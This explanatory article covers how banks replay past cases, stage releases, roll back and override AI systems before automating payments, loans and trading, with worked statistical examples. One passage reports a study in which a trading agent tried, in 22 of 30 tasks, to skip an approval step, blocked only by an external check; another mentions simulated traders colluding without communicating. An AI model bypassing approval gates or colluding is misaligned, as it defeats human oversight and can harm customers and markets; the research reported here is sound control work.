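# Replay testing, staged release, rollback and human override before automating high-stakes financial decisions

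## What are these safeguards, and what are they meant to prevent?

Replay testing, staged release, rollback and human override are safeguards for organisations that want an AI system to make decisions on its own. In a replay test, staff run the new system on recorded past cases, giving it only the information available at the time, and compare its decisions with what the organisation did and what followed. Staged release means giving the system live decisions in steps, starting with a small share. Rollback returns the running system to an earlier version, and override lets a named person block, change or stop a decision. These safeguards predate modern AI. Decades ago, lenders were already testing credit scores on historical data and trading firms were doing the same with their strategies, while software engineers developed staged release and rollback for ordinary programs.

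### What makes an automated decision high-stakes

An automated decision takes effect without a person approving that particular case first. Whether a system decides or only advises depends on how the organisation connects it. Suppose a model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.93. If an analyst sees the score and chooses whether to hold the payment, the model has given advice. If the payment software holds every payment that scores above 0.90, the decision is automated, and the customer may be the first person to notice it. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026), a review of research and bank deployments, makes the same distinction between a drafted memo, which a bank can check before anyone uses it, and a system that submits an order, which has already changed something by the time anyone looks.

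Practitioners say a human is "in the loop" when a person approves each decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" when a person monitors decisions as they happen and has the authority and practical means to intervene. Decisions with a human on the loop are still automated. The distinction matters more for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. An agent might look up an account, check the payee against a list of known fraudsters, write to the customer and then release the money, so a mistake in the lookup carries through to the release.

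Four properties make a decision high-stakes: the size of the possible harm, how hard it is to reverse, the number of cases and the speed at which decisions take effect. They need not occur together. A mortgage refusal can change a family's plans for years, but it comes one application at a time and there is usually time to appeal. Payments are the opposite sort of problem. Consider a bank, invented for illustration, that handles 1,000,000 payments a day. Its old system holds 5,000 of them as suspected fraud, or 0.5%, and the bank wants a new AI system to decide which ones to hold. A wrongly held payment may mean late rent or a missed house completion. A fraudulent payment that goes through may be beyond recovery within the hour. (The 995,000 payments that the old system lets through each day are automated decisions too, although few people would think of them that way.)

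Most individual mistakes here are modest, but their total can be large. At a million payments a day, or about 694 a minute, a faulty version that held 5% of payments instead of 0.5% would hold roughly 31 extra payments a minute, or about 1,900 in the first hour. The bank also cannot have people review every payment. At 30 seconds each, the work would take more than 8,300 hours a day, or nearly 1,200 people on seven-hour shifts.

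Sisodia proposes a matrix for deciding how much to delegate. One axis combines consequence with reversibility; the other is the strength of independent checking. When consequences are serious, people keep the decision if checks are weak; if checks are strong, the AI system may prepare an action, but a person must approve it. Decisions may run automatically only if they are minor or reversible and the bank can check them well, and even then only within limits and with monitoring and rollback. Sisodia offers the matrix as a synthesis, not a regulatory standard, and it leaves out volume and speed. On the matrix, a single held payment looks like a good candidate for automation because staff can release it in minutes. Holding 1,900 payments an hour is not a good candidate, and that difference is much of the reason for releasing a system in stages. Cao (2026) adds in *Before giving AI agents power,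 bankers should ask questions* that banks should establish who can intervene.

### The usual order

A replay test comes first because it puts no customer at risk. The bank in the example might run the new system on three months of past payments, about 90 million, and count how many confirmed frauds it would have held and how many genuine payments it would have stopped. People who build trading strategies and risk models call this kind of test a backtest.

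The next step is shadow mode, in which the new system receives live payments and records what it would have done, but only the old system's decisions reach customers. The new system now has to handle data that sometimes arrive late or incomplete, and respond as fast as the payment service requires.

In a limited live release, which engineers call a canary release, the new system decides a small, capped share of real cases. With a cap of 1%, it would decide 10,000 payments a day, and the fault described above would wrongly stop about 450 payments a day instead of 45,000. Full release follows if the results are satisfactory. Lenders have a related practice, called champion and challenger, in which they compare the system in use with its candidate replacement on live cases.

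To move from one stage to the next, the system must pass a promotion gate, which is a condition the bank writes down in advance. For example, the bank might require the new system to catch at least as much fraud in shadow mode as the old one while holding no more than 5,000 payments a day. Writing the condition in advance matters because a team that has spent a year on a system will be tempted to explain away a narrow failure.

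The bank needs other safeguards available at every stage. It keeps a decision record for each case, storing the inputs, versions, output and action in enough detail to reconstruct the decision. It also keeps earlier versions of the system ready for rollback. It sets override points, where a named person can block, change or stop a decision, and installs a kill switch, which immediately stops the system from acting, whether or not an earlier version takes over. Rollback differs from reversal, which means undoing or compensating for decisions already carried out. If the bank rolls back at noon, the new system stops holding payments, but this does not help customers whose rent failed to arrive that morning.

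| Safeguard | The failure it should catch or contain |
|---|---|
| Replay test | The system misjudges kinds of case that the organisation has already seen. |
| Shadow mode | The system copes with archived data but fails on live data or responds too slowly. |
| Limited live release | The system's own actions cause trouble that no recording could contain, e.g. fraudsters adapt to it. |
| Decision record | Nobody can establish afterwards which version made a bad decision, or on what information. |
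| Rollback | A new version proves worse than its predecessor and continues to decide. |
| Override point | The system gets a case wrong that a person with the right information would recognise. |
| Kill switch | The system does damage faster than staff can find the cause. |

### Trading orders, payments and loans

How much an organisation learns at each stage depends on how quickly its decisions take effect and how soon it finds out whether they were right.

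In electronic trading, an order may reach an exchange in a fraction of a second, and the firm learns almost at once whether it traded and at what price, although judging whether a strategy makes money takes much longer. A short, limited release can therefore reveal a lot about how orders behave, but losses can build up just as fast. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No one can approve such orders individually, so protection has to come from automatic limits and a kill switch. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, similarly traced the new risks of AI agents primarily to "the ability for something to be done at pace" in a Reuters interview carried in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*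 (2025).

Trading also exposes a limit that all these safeguards share. Each firm tests its own system, so it could complete every stage above and learn nothing about risks that arise when many systems act at once. According to Sisodia, Wharton School research shows that simulated traders that learn by trial and error can raise concerns about collusion without communicating or intending to collude. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a wider concern from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. Many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to react, even if every agent works as its owner intended.

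An instant payment leaves the account within seconds, but the victim of a fraud may not notice until that evening, or until they read a statement some weeks later. Card disputes can arrive months after the purchase. After a day of limited release, the bank in the example would know how many payments the new system had held, and probably how many customers had complained, but not yet how much fraud the system had let through. The early figures are most useful for spotting legitimate payments held by mistake, so a bank that widened the release based on them alone could end up with a system that holds too few payments.

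With consumer loans, the difficulty is that defaults take a long time to appear. A lender can usually wait a few hours or days for a person to review an application, so human approval is practical for loans, though not for orders or payments. But lenders commonly treat a borrower as in default only once a payment is 90 days overdue. With monthly instalments, even a borrower who never pays won't count as a default until about four months after the loan, and many others take a year or more to default. A month of limited release therefore provides very little evidence about the quality of the loans. If the lender goes to full release before that evidence arrives, it may accumulate a year of bad loans, which a rollback will not remove. Nobody can observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a gap in the historical data that researchers call selective labels.

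### How far banks let AI act

The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which covers AI in retail finance, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The best measure of this shift is the fourth Bank of England and FCA survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 participating firms, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those firms used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades,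 initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

These figures cover only agents, but a bank can also automate decisions with a conventional fraud model connected to its payment system. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered AI uses of every kind. Firms reported that 55% of these uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making. That 2% can't be compared with the 2% from 2026 to judge whether anything changed, because the earlier figure is a share of uses and the later one is a share of firms.

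JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production, but this evidently does not mean it is free to trade. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The Bank of England writes in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control agents, both individually and together.

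Several large US institutions have also restricted AI agents that customers bring from outside, as distinct from the banks' own systems. The broker Charles Schwab plans to let outside AI models read balances and investment research but not transfer money, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), and the head of Bank of America wants a person to take part in authorising a payment before the money leaves.

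Other surveys suggest far more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, against 2% in the UK survey. Different samples may explain part of the gap, but definitions probably explain more, since an agent that acts within predefined rules could count as autonomous in one survey and not in the other. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of adoption sceptically because the industry has no clear definition of what it is counting.

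Industry claims call for the same care. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, insists that the deployments it describes, including fraud detection in live contact centres, are production systems and not pilots. They may well be, but a production system can still leave every decision to a person. The regulators' survey also has weaknesses. It relies on what about a hundred firms chose to report about themselves, and the Bank and the FCA present it as evidence about those firms only. The firms had little reason to understate their controls, yet while 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

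## How are historical cases replayed through a new system?

Suppose the bank wants to know which of the 1,000,000 payments from one past day the new system would have held. Running the software is easy, and most of the work is in choosing the cases, restoring the information the bank had at the time and judging the payments on which the old and new systems disagree.

### Choosing cases and rebuilding the inputs

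Fraud is so rare that a random sample contains almost none of it. The UK digital bank Monzo, describing its own system in *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, puts fraud at one in 10,000 transactions. At that rate, the bank in the example would see about 100 frauds a day, and a random sample of 10,000 payments would contain about one. Testers who cannot replay everything therefore keep all the confirmed fraud and only a fraction of the genuine payments. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) built such a set from nine weeks of real payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It contained 16,140 payments, of which 813 (about 5%) were fraudulent. Testers can use a set like this to measure how well a system recognises fraud, but to estimate how many customers it would inconvenience in a day, they have to scale the genuine payments back up.

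The set also needs genuine payments that look odd, such as a house deposit or a first transfer abroad, and enough payments from each customer group to detect a change in its hold rate. If a group has 200 payments in the test and its hold rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the tester sees two holds instead of one, which could easily be chance. With 20,000 payments, the same change shows up as 200 holds instead of 100.

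Every replay should include past incidents. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), Song proposes that experts turn each production failure into a permanent test case. They may retire a case through formal review when the rules change, but nobody may drop one because the new version fails it.

For each payment, the new system should receive what the bank knew when the payment arrived. This is hard because a fraud system uses information of different ages. At Monzo, some inputs come from the payment itself, some are running figures, such as the customer's spending so far that day, and others are totals that the bank refreshes periodically. For a payment made at 10:14, the running figure must include only activity up to 10:14. A periodic total, such as a yearly one, must be the value in the database at that time, even if it was already out of date. If testers recalculate everything from today's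 corrected records, the new system gets better information than it would have had, which is a form of look-ahead leakage.

Monzo makes replay easier by writing its fraud controls as pure functions, whose output depends only on their inputs, and by storing the inputs and output of every run. Engineers can then run a changed control on the stored inputs. If the new system needs information that the old one never used, they have to reconstruct it from dated records.

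A simple way to check the reconstruction is to run the old system on it. If the old system is a fixed model, it should hold the same 5,000 payments as it did originally, and each mismatch points to an input that the testers rebuilt wrongly. *Trace2Eval* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that write software, repeating the original tool calls in a rebuilt workspace and comparing the results with the recorded ones.

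The new system's actions must not reach customers during the test. Monzo uses a separate component to carry out actions, so a bank with a similar design can leave that component out and write the decisions to a file. An agent needs more care because it acts through tools. The tester replaces every tool that can move money or send a message with a harmless stand-in, and keeps passwords for the real systems out of the test environment.

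### One day of payments

The table shows the bank's results for the day. The whole example is invented, but the total number of frauds matches Monzo's rate of one in 10,000.

| Decision in the replay | Payments | Of which fraud |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both systems hold | 3,500 | 60 |
| Only the old system holds | 1,500 | 12 |
| Only the new system holds | 1,000 | 20 |
| Neither system holds | 994,000 | 8 |

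The old and new systems agree on 997,500 of the 1,000,000 payments, or 99.75%, but almost all of that agreement comes from payments that no sensible system would stop. The old system let 995,000 payments through, so a system that never held anything would agree with it 99.5% of the time. Both systems held 3,500, or 58%, of the 6,000 payments that at least one of them held. The new system would release 30% of the payments the old one held.

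The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the new system holds more payments or fewer. The rate would also be 99.75% if the new system released 2,500 of the old system's 5,000 daily holds and added none, or if it kept all 5,000 and added 2,500. It would hold 2,500 payments a day in the first case and 7,500 in the second.

The 2,500 disagreements are the payments the bank would treat differently if it switched systems, so reviewers should spend most of their time on them. At five minutes each, reviewing all of them would take about 208 hours, or 30 seven-hour working days. The bank could instead review the 32 known frauds, the largest payments, and a few hundred chosen at random from those held only by the old system and a few hundred from those held only by the new one. Reviewers should not know which system held a payment, because people who built the new system may otherwise find reasons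 to side with it. They should also sample the agreements, because the new system repeats some of the old one's mistakes. Both systems missed the same eight frauds and held the same 3,440 genuine payments.

The bank learns of fraud among the payments that the old system let through when customers report it, so it should choose a day old enough for most reports to have arrived. For payments that the old system stopped, the bank knows whether they were fraudulent only if staff investigated or the customer confirmed the payment (the selective labels problem again).

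On the frauds, the new system catches 80 and the old one 72. Song recommends McNemar's test to judge whether a difference like this is more than luck. The test uses only the cases where the two systems disagree. If *b* is the number of frauds that only the new system catches and *c* the number that only the old one catches, the test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*). Here *b* is 20 and *c* is 12, so the statistic is (8 − 1)² / 32, or about 1.5. Significance at the usual 5% level requires 3.84, so one day of cases isn't enough. If the same pattern held for a week, *b* would be 140, *c* would be 84, and the statistic would be 13.5.

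Even a week of data can mislead, because the test assumes that frauds are independent. In one week of the Coinbase data, 206 of the 235 frauds came from a single coordinated attack. A system that happened to recognise that one attack would look much better than a system that missed it.

The new system holds 500 fewer payments in total and catches more fraud, but it can still hold more payments from one group. Suppose that 20,000 of the day's payments come from people who recently moved to the country. The old system held 100 of these (0.5%) and the new one holds 400 (2%), while holds for everyone else fall from 4,900 to 4,100. The group's risk of a held payment quadruples, and it accounts for at least 300 of the 1,000 payments held only by the new system, despite making just 2% of all payments. The bank would need to check whether those extra holds stop enough fraud to justify them, which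 requires breaking the results down by group.

Averages can hide poor results on large payments as well as poor results for particular groups of people. When Tan and colleagues had a language model score payments on its own, the share of frauds it caught was 5.0 percentage points higher than a conventional model's, but the share of the money at stake was 7.6 points lower. It was evidently better at finding small frauds than large ones. Because averages can hide such differences, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on testing financial AI, recommends reporting the worst cases and the results for each category.

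According to INFORMS's *Simulations in Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), institutions must vet changes to their anti-money-laundering rules against historical data, and a simulation can estimate the number of alerts and the effect on true and false positives. Other decisions need a more detailed comparison than "held" or "not held". *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a live trading system whose developers run recorded inputs through both the old and new instructions, then list which holdings the portfolio manager added, dropped or resized.

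The bank should write the promotion gate for this stage before anyone sees the results, because with several measures and dozens of groups, somebody looking afterwards can nearly always find a comparison that favours the new system. Besides the conditions on fraud caught and total holds, the gate might require the new system to pass every past incident and keep each group's rate of wrongful holds below a stated limit. Song would set a separate threshold for each kind of case, with 100% for safety rules and perhaps 95% for ordinary quality, so that a gain in one cannot offset a failure in another. In the example, the new system would pass on total fraud and total holds but could still fail because of its results for recent arrivals.

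### When the system is an agent

An agent's next input depends on what it has just done, whereas a fraud model scores a payment in one step, so its decision cannot alter its inputs. The simplest replay gives a new version of the agent the tool responses recorded for the old one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes using this method on past technical investigations and comparing the new model's observations, inferences and final verdict with the originals.

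Replaying archived responses works as long as the new agent makes the same requests as the old one. Suppose the old agent looked up an account, checked the payee against the fraud list and released the payment. The new agent does the same two checks, then writes to the customer to ask whether somebody phoned and told them to send the money. The archive contains no reply to that message because the old agent never sent it.

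Some differences are harmless, such as the new agent checking the payee before the account. But a replay that returns recorded responses in their original order would then give the agent the wrong response. Song avoids this by matching each response to the content of the request, regardless of order. If the agent requests something that was never recorded, the tester has to stop, simulate the response or branch.

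**Stopping** the replay is the most honest choice but often the least informative. The tester marks the case as unresolved and reports the number of such cases. If the new agent contacts the customer in 30% of cases and the replay drops all of them, the remaining 70% are cases in which it behaved much like its predecessor. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that stops when the agent calls a recorded step more or fewer times than it did originally. The tool does not detect a change of order that leaves the counts the same.

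Their tool can also run one part of an old incident live and take the rest from the recording. One of their six test incidents involved a request to sell about $1,000 of shares. The order tool treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. A replay that takes everything from the recording always returns the bad sale, so it can't show whether a programmer has fixed the order tool. When Chawla and Koul ran the order tool live on the recorded request, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code, as it did for the other five incidents.

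The researchers then planted 192 small errors in the corrected tools, and their tests caught 51. Most of the others had no effect on the recorded request, so no test built from that recording could have found them. None of the missed errors let the original unsafe action through. This is a good reason for a bank to test each past incident both in its original form and in several variants with different amounts and currencies. The study shows that the method works but not how many real faults it would find, because it used scripted stand-ins for the language models and the researchers wrote the incidents and tests together.

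**Simulating** the missing response is fairly safe for a simple lookup, which ordinary software can answer from archived data, but much riskier when the agent changes something. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to predict what a tool would do, given its code and the exact state of the data beforehand. The models got the resulting state right 99% to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. The simulated message often looked correct even though the underlying data were wrong. In a bank's replay, the agent might read that it had held a payment when the simulated account had already paid out. The models ran without extended reasoning, and better models may be more accurate, but there is little reason to use a language model where a conventional copy of the tool would work.

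A tester can check such a copy against real interactions. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes checking 14 simulated workplace tools this way, using 50 real interactions, half successful and half failed. The researchers first restored the state of the data before each interaction. Making half the sample failures is sensible because error messages often determine what an agent tries next.

Customers are harder to simulate than tools. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with real purchase outcomes and finds that the distortion is concentrated among people who did not buy. The equivalent in fraud might be a customer who ignores the bank's message, or who lies because the fraudster is still on the phone. Asking the customer matters most in these cases, and a simulated customer who cooperates would make the new agent look better than it is.

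**Branching** means restoring the situation at the point where the agents diverge and letting the new agent continue from there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the result as a separate branch, so that it is clear whether each later event belongs to the original run or the changed one. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, used branching to measure how quickly recordings stop matching what happens after a change. In about 900 runs on software-repair tasks, she let an agent work for a while, rebuilt its environment, and continued with a different language model. When the switch came early, only 3% to 8% of the later recorded states still matched those in the new run.

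Gonuguntla also tested whether recordings could be used to predict the outcome of a switch. The predictions missed all three cases in which switching solved the task and included two successes that did not happen. Five cases are very few, and the models were small and rarely solved anything, but the loss of valid states is still clear. Branching also suits software better than banking. Gonuguntla could rebuild a programming environment almost perfectly by repeating the commands. A bank can restore a copy of its accounts but not the customer's state of mind at the time, so its branches will still need simulated replies.

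### The unchanged rerun

Many language models give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the computer groups requests. Suppose the bank runs the new system twice on the same day's payments without changing anything, and 600 payments get a different decision the second time. Some of the 2,500 disagreements are then due to chance, and another run would produce a different list. Without the second run, reviewers could spend days trying to explain differences that arose by chance.

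*Replay and improve*, a manual from the software vendor ZenML, describes three runs: the original, a reproduction with nothing changed, and a version with one change. The tester compares the changed version with the reproduction, which serves as the control. If the reproduction doesn't match the original, the manual advises finding the source of the variation before going further.

Sometimes the variation between runs can't be eliminated. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015), a tool for testing ordinary software, handles this by sending each request to one copy of the new version and two copies of the old. Differences between the two old copies are noise. If the new version differs from the old about as often as the old copies differ from each other, the tool ignores the difference.

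In Gonuguntla's controls, which branched early without changing the model, 74% of the recorded states remained valid for one model and only 27% for the other. For the second model, most of the mismatch after a switch would therefore have appeared without the switch, and a tester without a control would have blamed the new model for all of it.

A replay test that compares only final decisions can miss differences in what the system did. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented compliance and data-quality cases. The share of cases in which every repeat reached the same decision ranged from 64% to 100%, depending on the model and task. One agent repeated its decision on 84% of the data-quality cases but its sequence of tool calls on only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one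 called the tool for alerting a person.

Repeating a case more times reveals more variation in a system's answers. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. Two systems are therefore comparable only if testers run them equally often. For safety rules, Song counts a case as passed only if the agent succeeds in every one of three to five runs. This is stricter than a single run, but an agent that gets a case wrong one time in ten will still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time.

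### QuantHarness and SR-Fraud

*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes QuantHarness, a system that controls how agents develop trading strategies. An agent that can keep revising a strategy after seeing its backtest results will eventually find one that fits the past by chance, which makes the backtest unreliable. To prevent this, QuantHarness uses software outside the agent to control what information the agent receives at each stage, which tools it can use and whether later stages may rely on its work.

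In the open-ended research tasks, the agent may test candidates up to three times on data from September to December 2025, against an objective set before the run. QuantHarness then selects the best eligible candidate, fixes its design and runs it once on data from January to May 2026. The agent never receives the result, and if the final run fails, there is no second attempt.

Mao and colleagues first measured whether agents built the strategies they were asked for. A strategy counted as a success only if it ran, met every explicit requirement and left evidence that it had done so. On 97 tasks using Chinese shares, QuantHarness succeeded on 90.72%, compared with 74.23% to 84.54% for four general-purpose coding agents using the same language model.

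The researchers also tried to break the controls on 30 tasks. Given the chance to avoid a delay by building its data before approval, the agent tried to do so in 22 of them. The software blocked all 22 attempts, but they all went through when the check was removed. In another test, the researchers swapped the approved strategy for a different one in 14 tasks before QuantHarness could freeze it. An identity check caught every swap, and none was caught without it. A bank needs the same check, or it may replay one version and release another. Limiting the agent's information made less difference in normal use, where 25 of 30 first attempts succeeded with the limits and 23 without.

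On the ten daily tasks with open-ended trading rules, QuantHarness's strategies still lost an average of 3.27% a year in the final period, and those of the other coding agents lost more. Strategies based on trained models made small average gains. The same researchers designed the system and the tasks, and five months is a short test of any strategy. Even so, the single final run was useful because it showed losses that the agent had no chance to tune away.

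SR-Fraud, the Coinbase system, learns from past frauds, but the bank or exchange finds out about them late. Tan and colleagues therefore replayed the payments in time order and hid each week's outcomes for two more weekly cycles before the system could use them to propose new rules. Separate software checked each rule before adding it. The best version caught 8.1 percentage points more of the frauds than a regularly retrained conventional model. Its precision, the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, was 0.3 points higher, which could easily be chance.

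The researchers acknowledge two gaps in the replay. Payments that SR-Fraud would have blocked still appeared in customers' later histories, as if they had gone through. The researchers also did not repeat the full replay, because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the decisions would vary between identical runs.

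## Why can a system pass a replay and still fail in live use?

In the bank's replay, the new system caught 80 of the day's 100 frauds and held 4,500 payments instead of 5,000. It could still do worse than the old system in live use, even if the testers rebuilt every input correctly. The records lack outcomes for payments the old system stopped and for actions it never took. A language model may have learned in training how the past turned out, and a team that tests enough versions will find one that passes by luck. Finally, fraudsters and markets respond to a live system in ways that no recording contains.

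### Outcomes nobody observed

A replay can miss a serious mistake because the outcomes of refused cases are missing, a problem called selective labels. Suppose a lender's old system refused everyone with a recent court judgment for debt, and the new one ignores judgments. The replay won't expose the mistake, because nobody in the repayment records has a recent judgment. In live use the new system will approve these applicants, and the lender will learn of the mistake months later.

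Loans to the applicants a lender normally accepts can go bad much less often than loans to applicants as a whole. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied the online lender Monedo, which made 1,967 small loans in Spain to applicants it approved at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad (the borrower was behind for at least three consecutive months), compared with 39% of loans to borrowers Monedo accepted in the usual way. If Monedo normally accepted 30% of applicants, the middle of its historical range, about 78% of loans to those it refused would have gone bad.

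Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the data. The crudest version marks them all as defaulters. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model this way, it had a 67% chance of ranking a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one, compared with 80% for a model that ignored refused applicants. Their own method adds estimates only for refused applicants who are not too different from the accepted ones and whose outcome a simple model predicts with confidence. It raised the figure to 82%. They describe the potential of reject inference as modest, which seems fair, since the gain was two points and they tested their own method on one lender's data.

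They had more success evaluating a finished model. They randomly assigned each refused applicant an outcome, using the default probability from the lender's earlier scores, and then measured the model's accuracy. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. Testing on accepted borrowers alone misjudged the model's ranking accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and this method reduced the error to about one point. It works less well if staff overrode the old scores for reasons not recorded in the data.

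The best remedy is to approve a small random share of the cases that the system would refuse. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe came to do this. Stripe trained a fraud model on payments from 2013 and used it to block payments with high scores. A year later it trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and the results were much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model, which had been blocking the payments that the second one needed to learn from, rather than to fraudsters adapting.

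Stripe's first solution was to let through 5% of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's illustration, a system gives 100,000 of 1,000,000 payments a high score and lets 5,000 of those through. Of these, 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the high-scoring group contains about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds have low scores, so the system identifies about 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Stripe later let through more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model was least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores.

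If the bank in the example released a random 5% of its 5,000 daily holds, it would let through 250 payments, including three or four of the 72 known frauds. It could avoid that loss by investigating the 250 thoroughly before releasing them. A lender can't do the same, because it has to make a loan to find out whether someone repays. About 1,300 of Monedo's random loans went bad, which cost the company money and presumably hurt many of the borrowers too. Lenders can limit the damage by keeping these loans small.

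Without a random share, a replay tests new holds much better than new releases. Stripe lets businesses test a proposed rule on their past payments. If the rule would block more payments, the business can see how many of them were later disputed by customers. If the rule would allow payments that Stripe used to block, Stripe warns in its guide that the business can't know which would have been fraudulent. The bank should therefore trust the replay's results more for the 1,000 payments that only the new system holds than for the 1,500 that it would newly release.

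### Actions the old system never took

Many systems choose among several actions, and the records show the result of only one. Researchers call the task of judging a new system from an old system's choices off-policy evaluation, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. The standard method, the inverse-propensity estimate, gives more weight to recorded actions that the new system would take more often than the old one did:

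V = (1/n) Σ [π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)] · r

Here *n* is the number of cases, *x* is the information about a case, *a* is the action the old system took and *r* is the result, for instance in pounds. π_old(a|x) is the probability that the old system takes action *a* given *x*, and π_new(a|x) is the same probability for the new system.

In an example with 1,000 borderline payments, 100 are fraudulent. The old system holds 20% of the 1,000 at random and releases the rest, while the new one would hold 60%. Releasing a fraudulent payment costs £400 and holding a genuine one costs £20.

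| Recorded action | Payments | Recorded cost | Weight | Weighted cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Released | 800 | £32,000 (80 frauds) | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | £16,000 |
| Held | 200 | £3,600 (180 genuine) | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | £10,800 |

The weighted costs total £26,800, or £26.80 per payment, against £35.60 under the old system. The estimate is correct here because the old system took each action some of the time.

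Now suppose the old system released all 1,000 payments. Every recorded payment gets a weight of 0.4 / 1, and the 100 frauds produce an estimated cost of £16 per payment. The true cost is still £26.80. The missing £10.80 is the cost of holding genuine payments, which the estimate counts as zero because the records contain no held payments. A system that held all 1,000 would appear to cost nothing but would actually cost £18 per payment. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the bias equals the expected result of the actions the old system never took, so more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

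Rare actions cause a milder problem. If the old system had held 1% of the payments instead of 20%, each of the ten holds would have a weight of 60, and the estimate would depend heavily on those ten. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where *w* is the weight of each case. It is 500 when the old system holds 20% and only about 28 when it holds 1%. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) recommends using it to identify risky estimates in advance. But the effective sample size gives no warning if the old system never held anything, because all the weights are then equal and it comes out at the full 1,000. Testers should also check the average weight, which should be close to 1. With no past holds it is 0.4, because the records contain no evidence about the 60% of payments that the new system would hold.

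Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts the result of each action. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from the model's prediction for the new system's choice and correct it wherever the old system made the same choice:

V = (1/n) Σ { m(x, a_new) + [r − m(x, a)] · 1(a = a_new) / π_old(a|x) }

The prediction is *m*, and 1(a = a_new) equals 1 when the two systems chose the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose the new system would hold all 1,000 payments and the model predicts that each hold costs £15. The 200 recorded holds cost £18 on average, so the prediction is £3 too low. Each recorded hold has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the correction is 200 × 5 × £3 / 1,000 = £3, which raises the estimate to the true figure of £18.

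The doubly robust method is unbiased if either the predictions or the assumed probabilities are right, because its bias is the average product of the two errors. If the predictions were £3 out and the probabilities about 10% out, the bias would be about 30p. Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine public datasets in which they knew the result of every action but hid all except one. The prediction model alone was badly biased. The inverse-propensity and doubly robust estimates were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less.

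But if the old system never held a payment, there are no recorded holds to correct the model, and the estimate stays at £15. Refused loans raise the same problem. When Kozodoi and colleagues adapted doubly robust estimation to Monedo's data, the estimated share of bad loans was off by about 12 percentage points, compared with under 4 when they ignored the refused applicants.

A simpler method needs neither weights nor predictions. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used records of about 40 million visits to Yahoo's front page during which the site picked the main story at random from about 20. They ran a new selection method on these records and kept only the visits where it picked the story the visitor had actually seen. About one visit in 20 matches, so 40 million visits leave roughly two million,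 which form a fair sample of how the new method would have performed. The estimated click rates closely matched those from live use over the same ten days.

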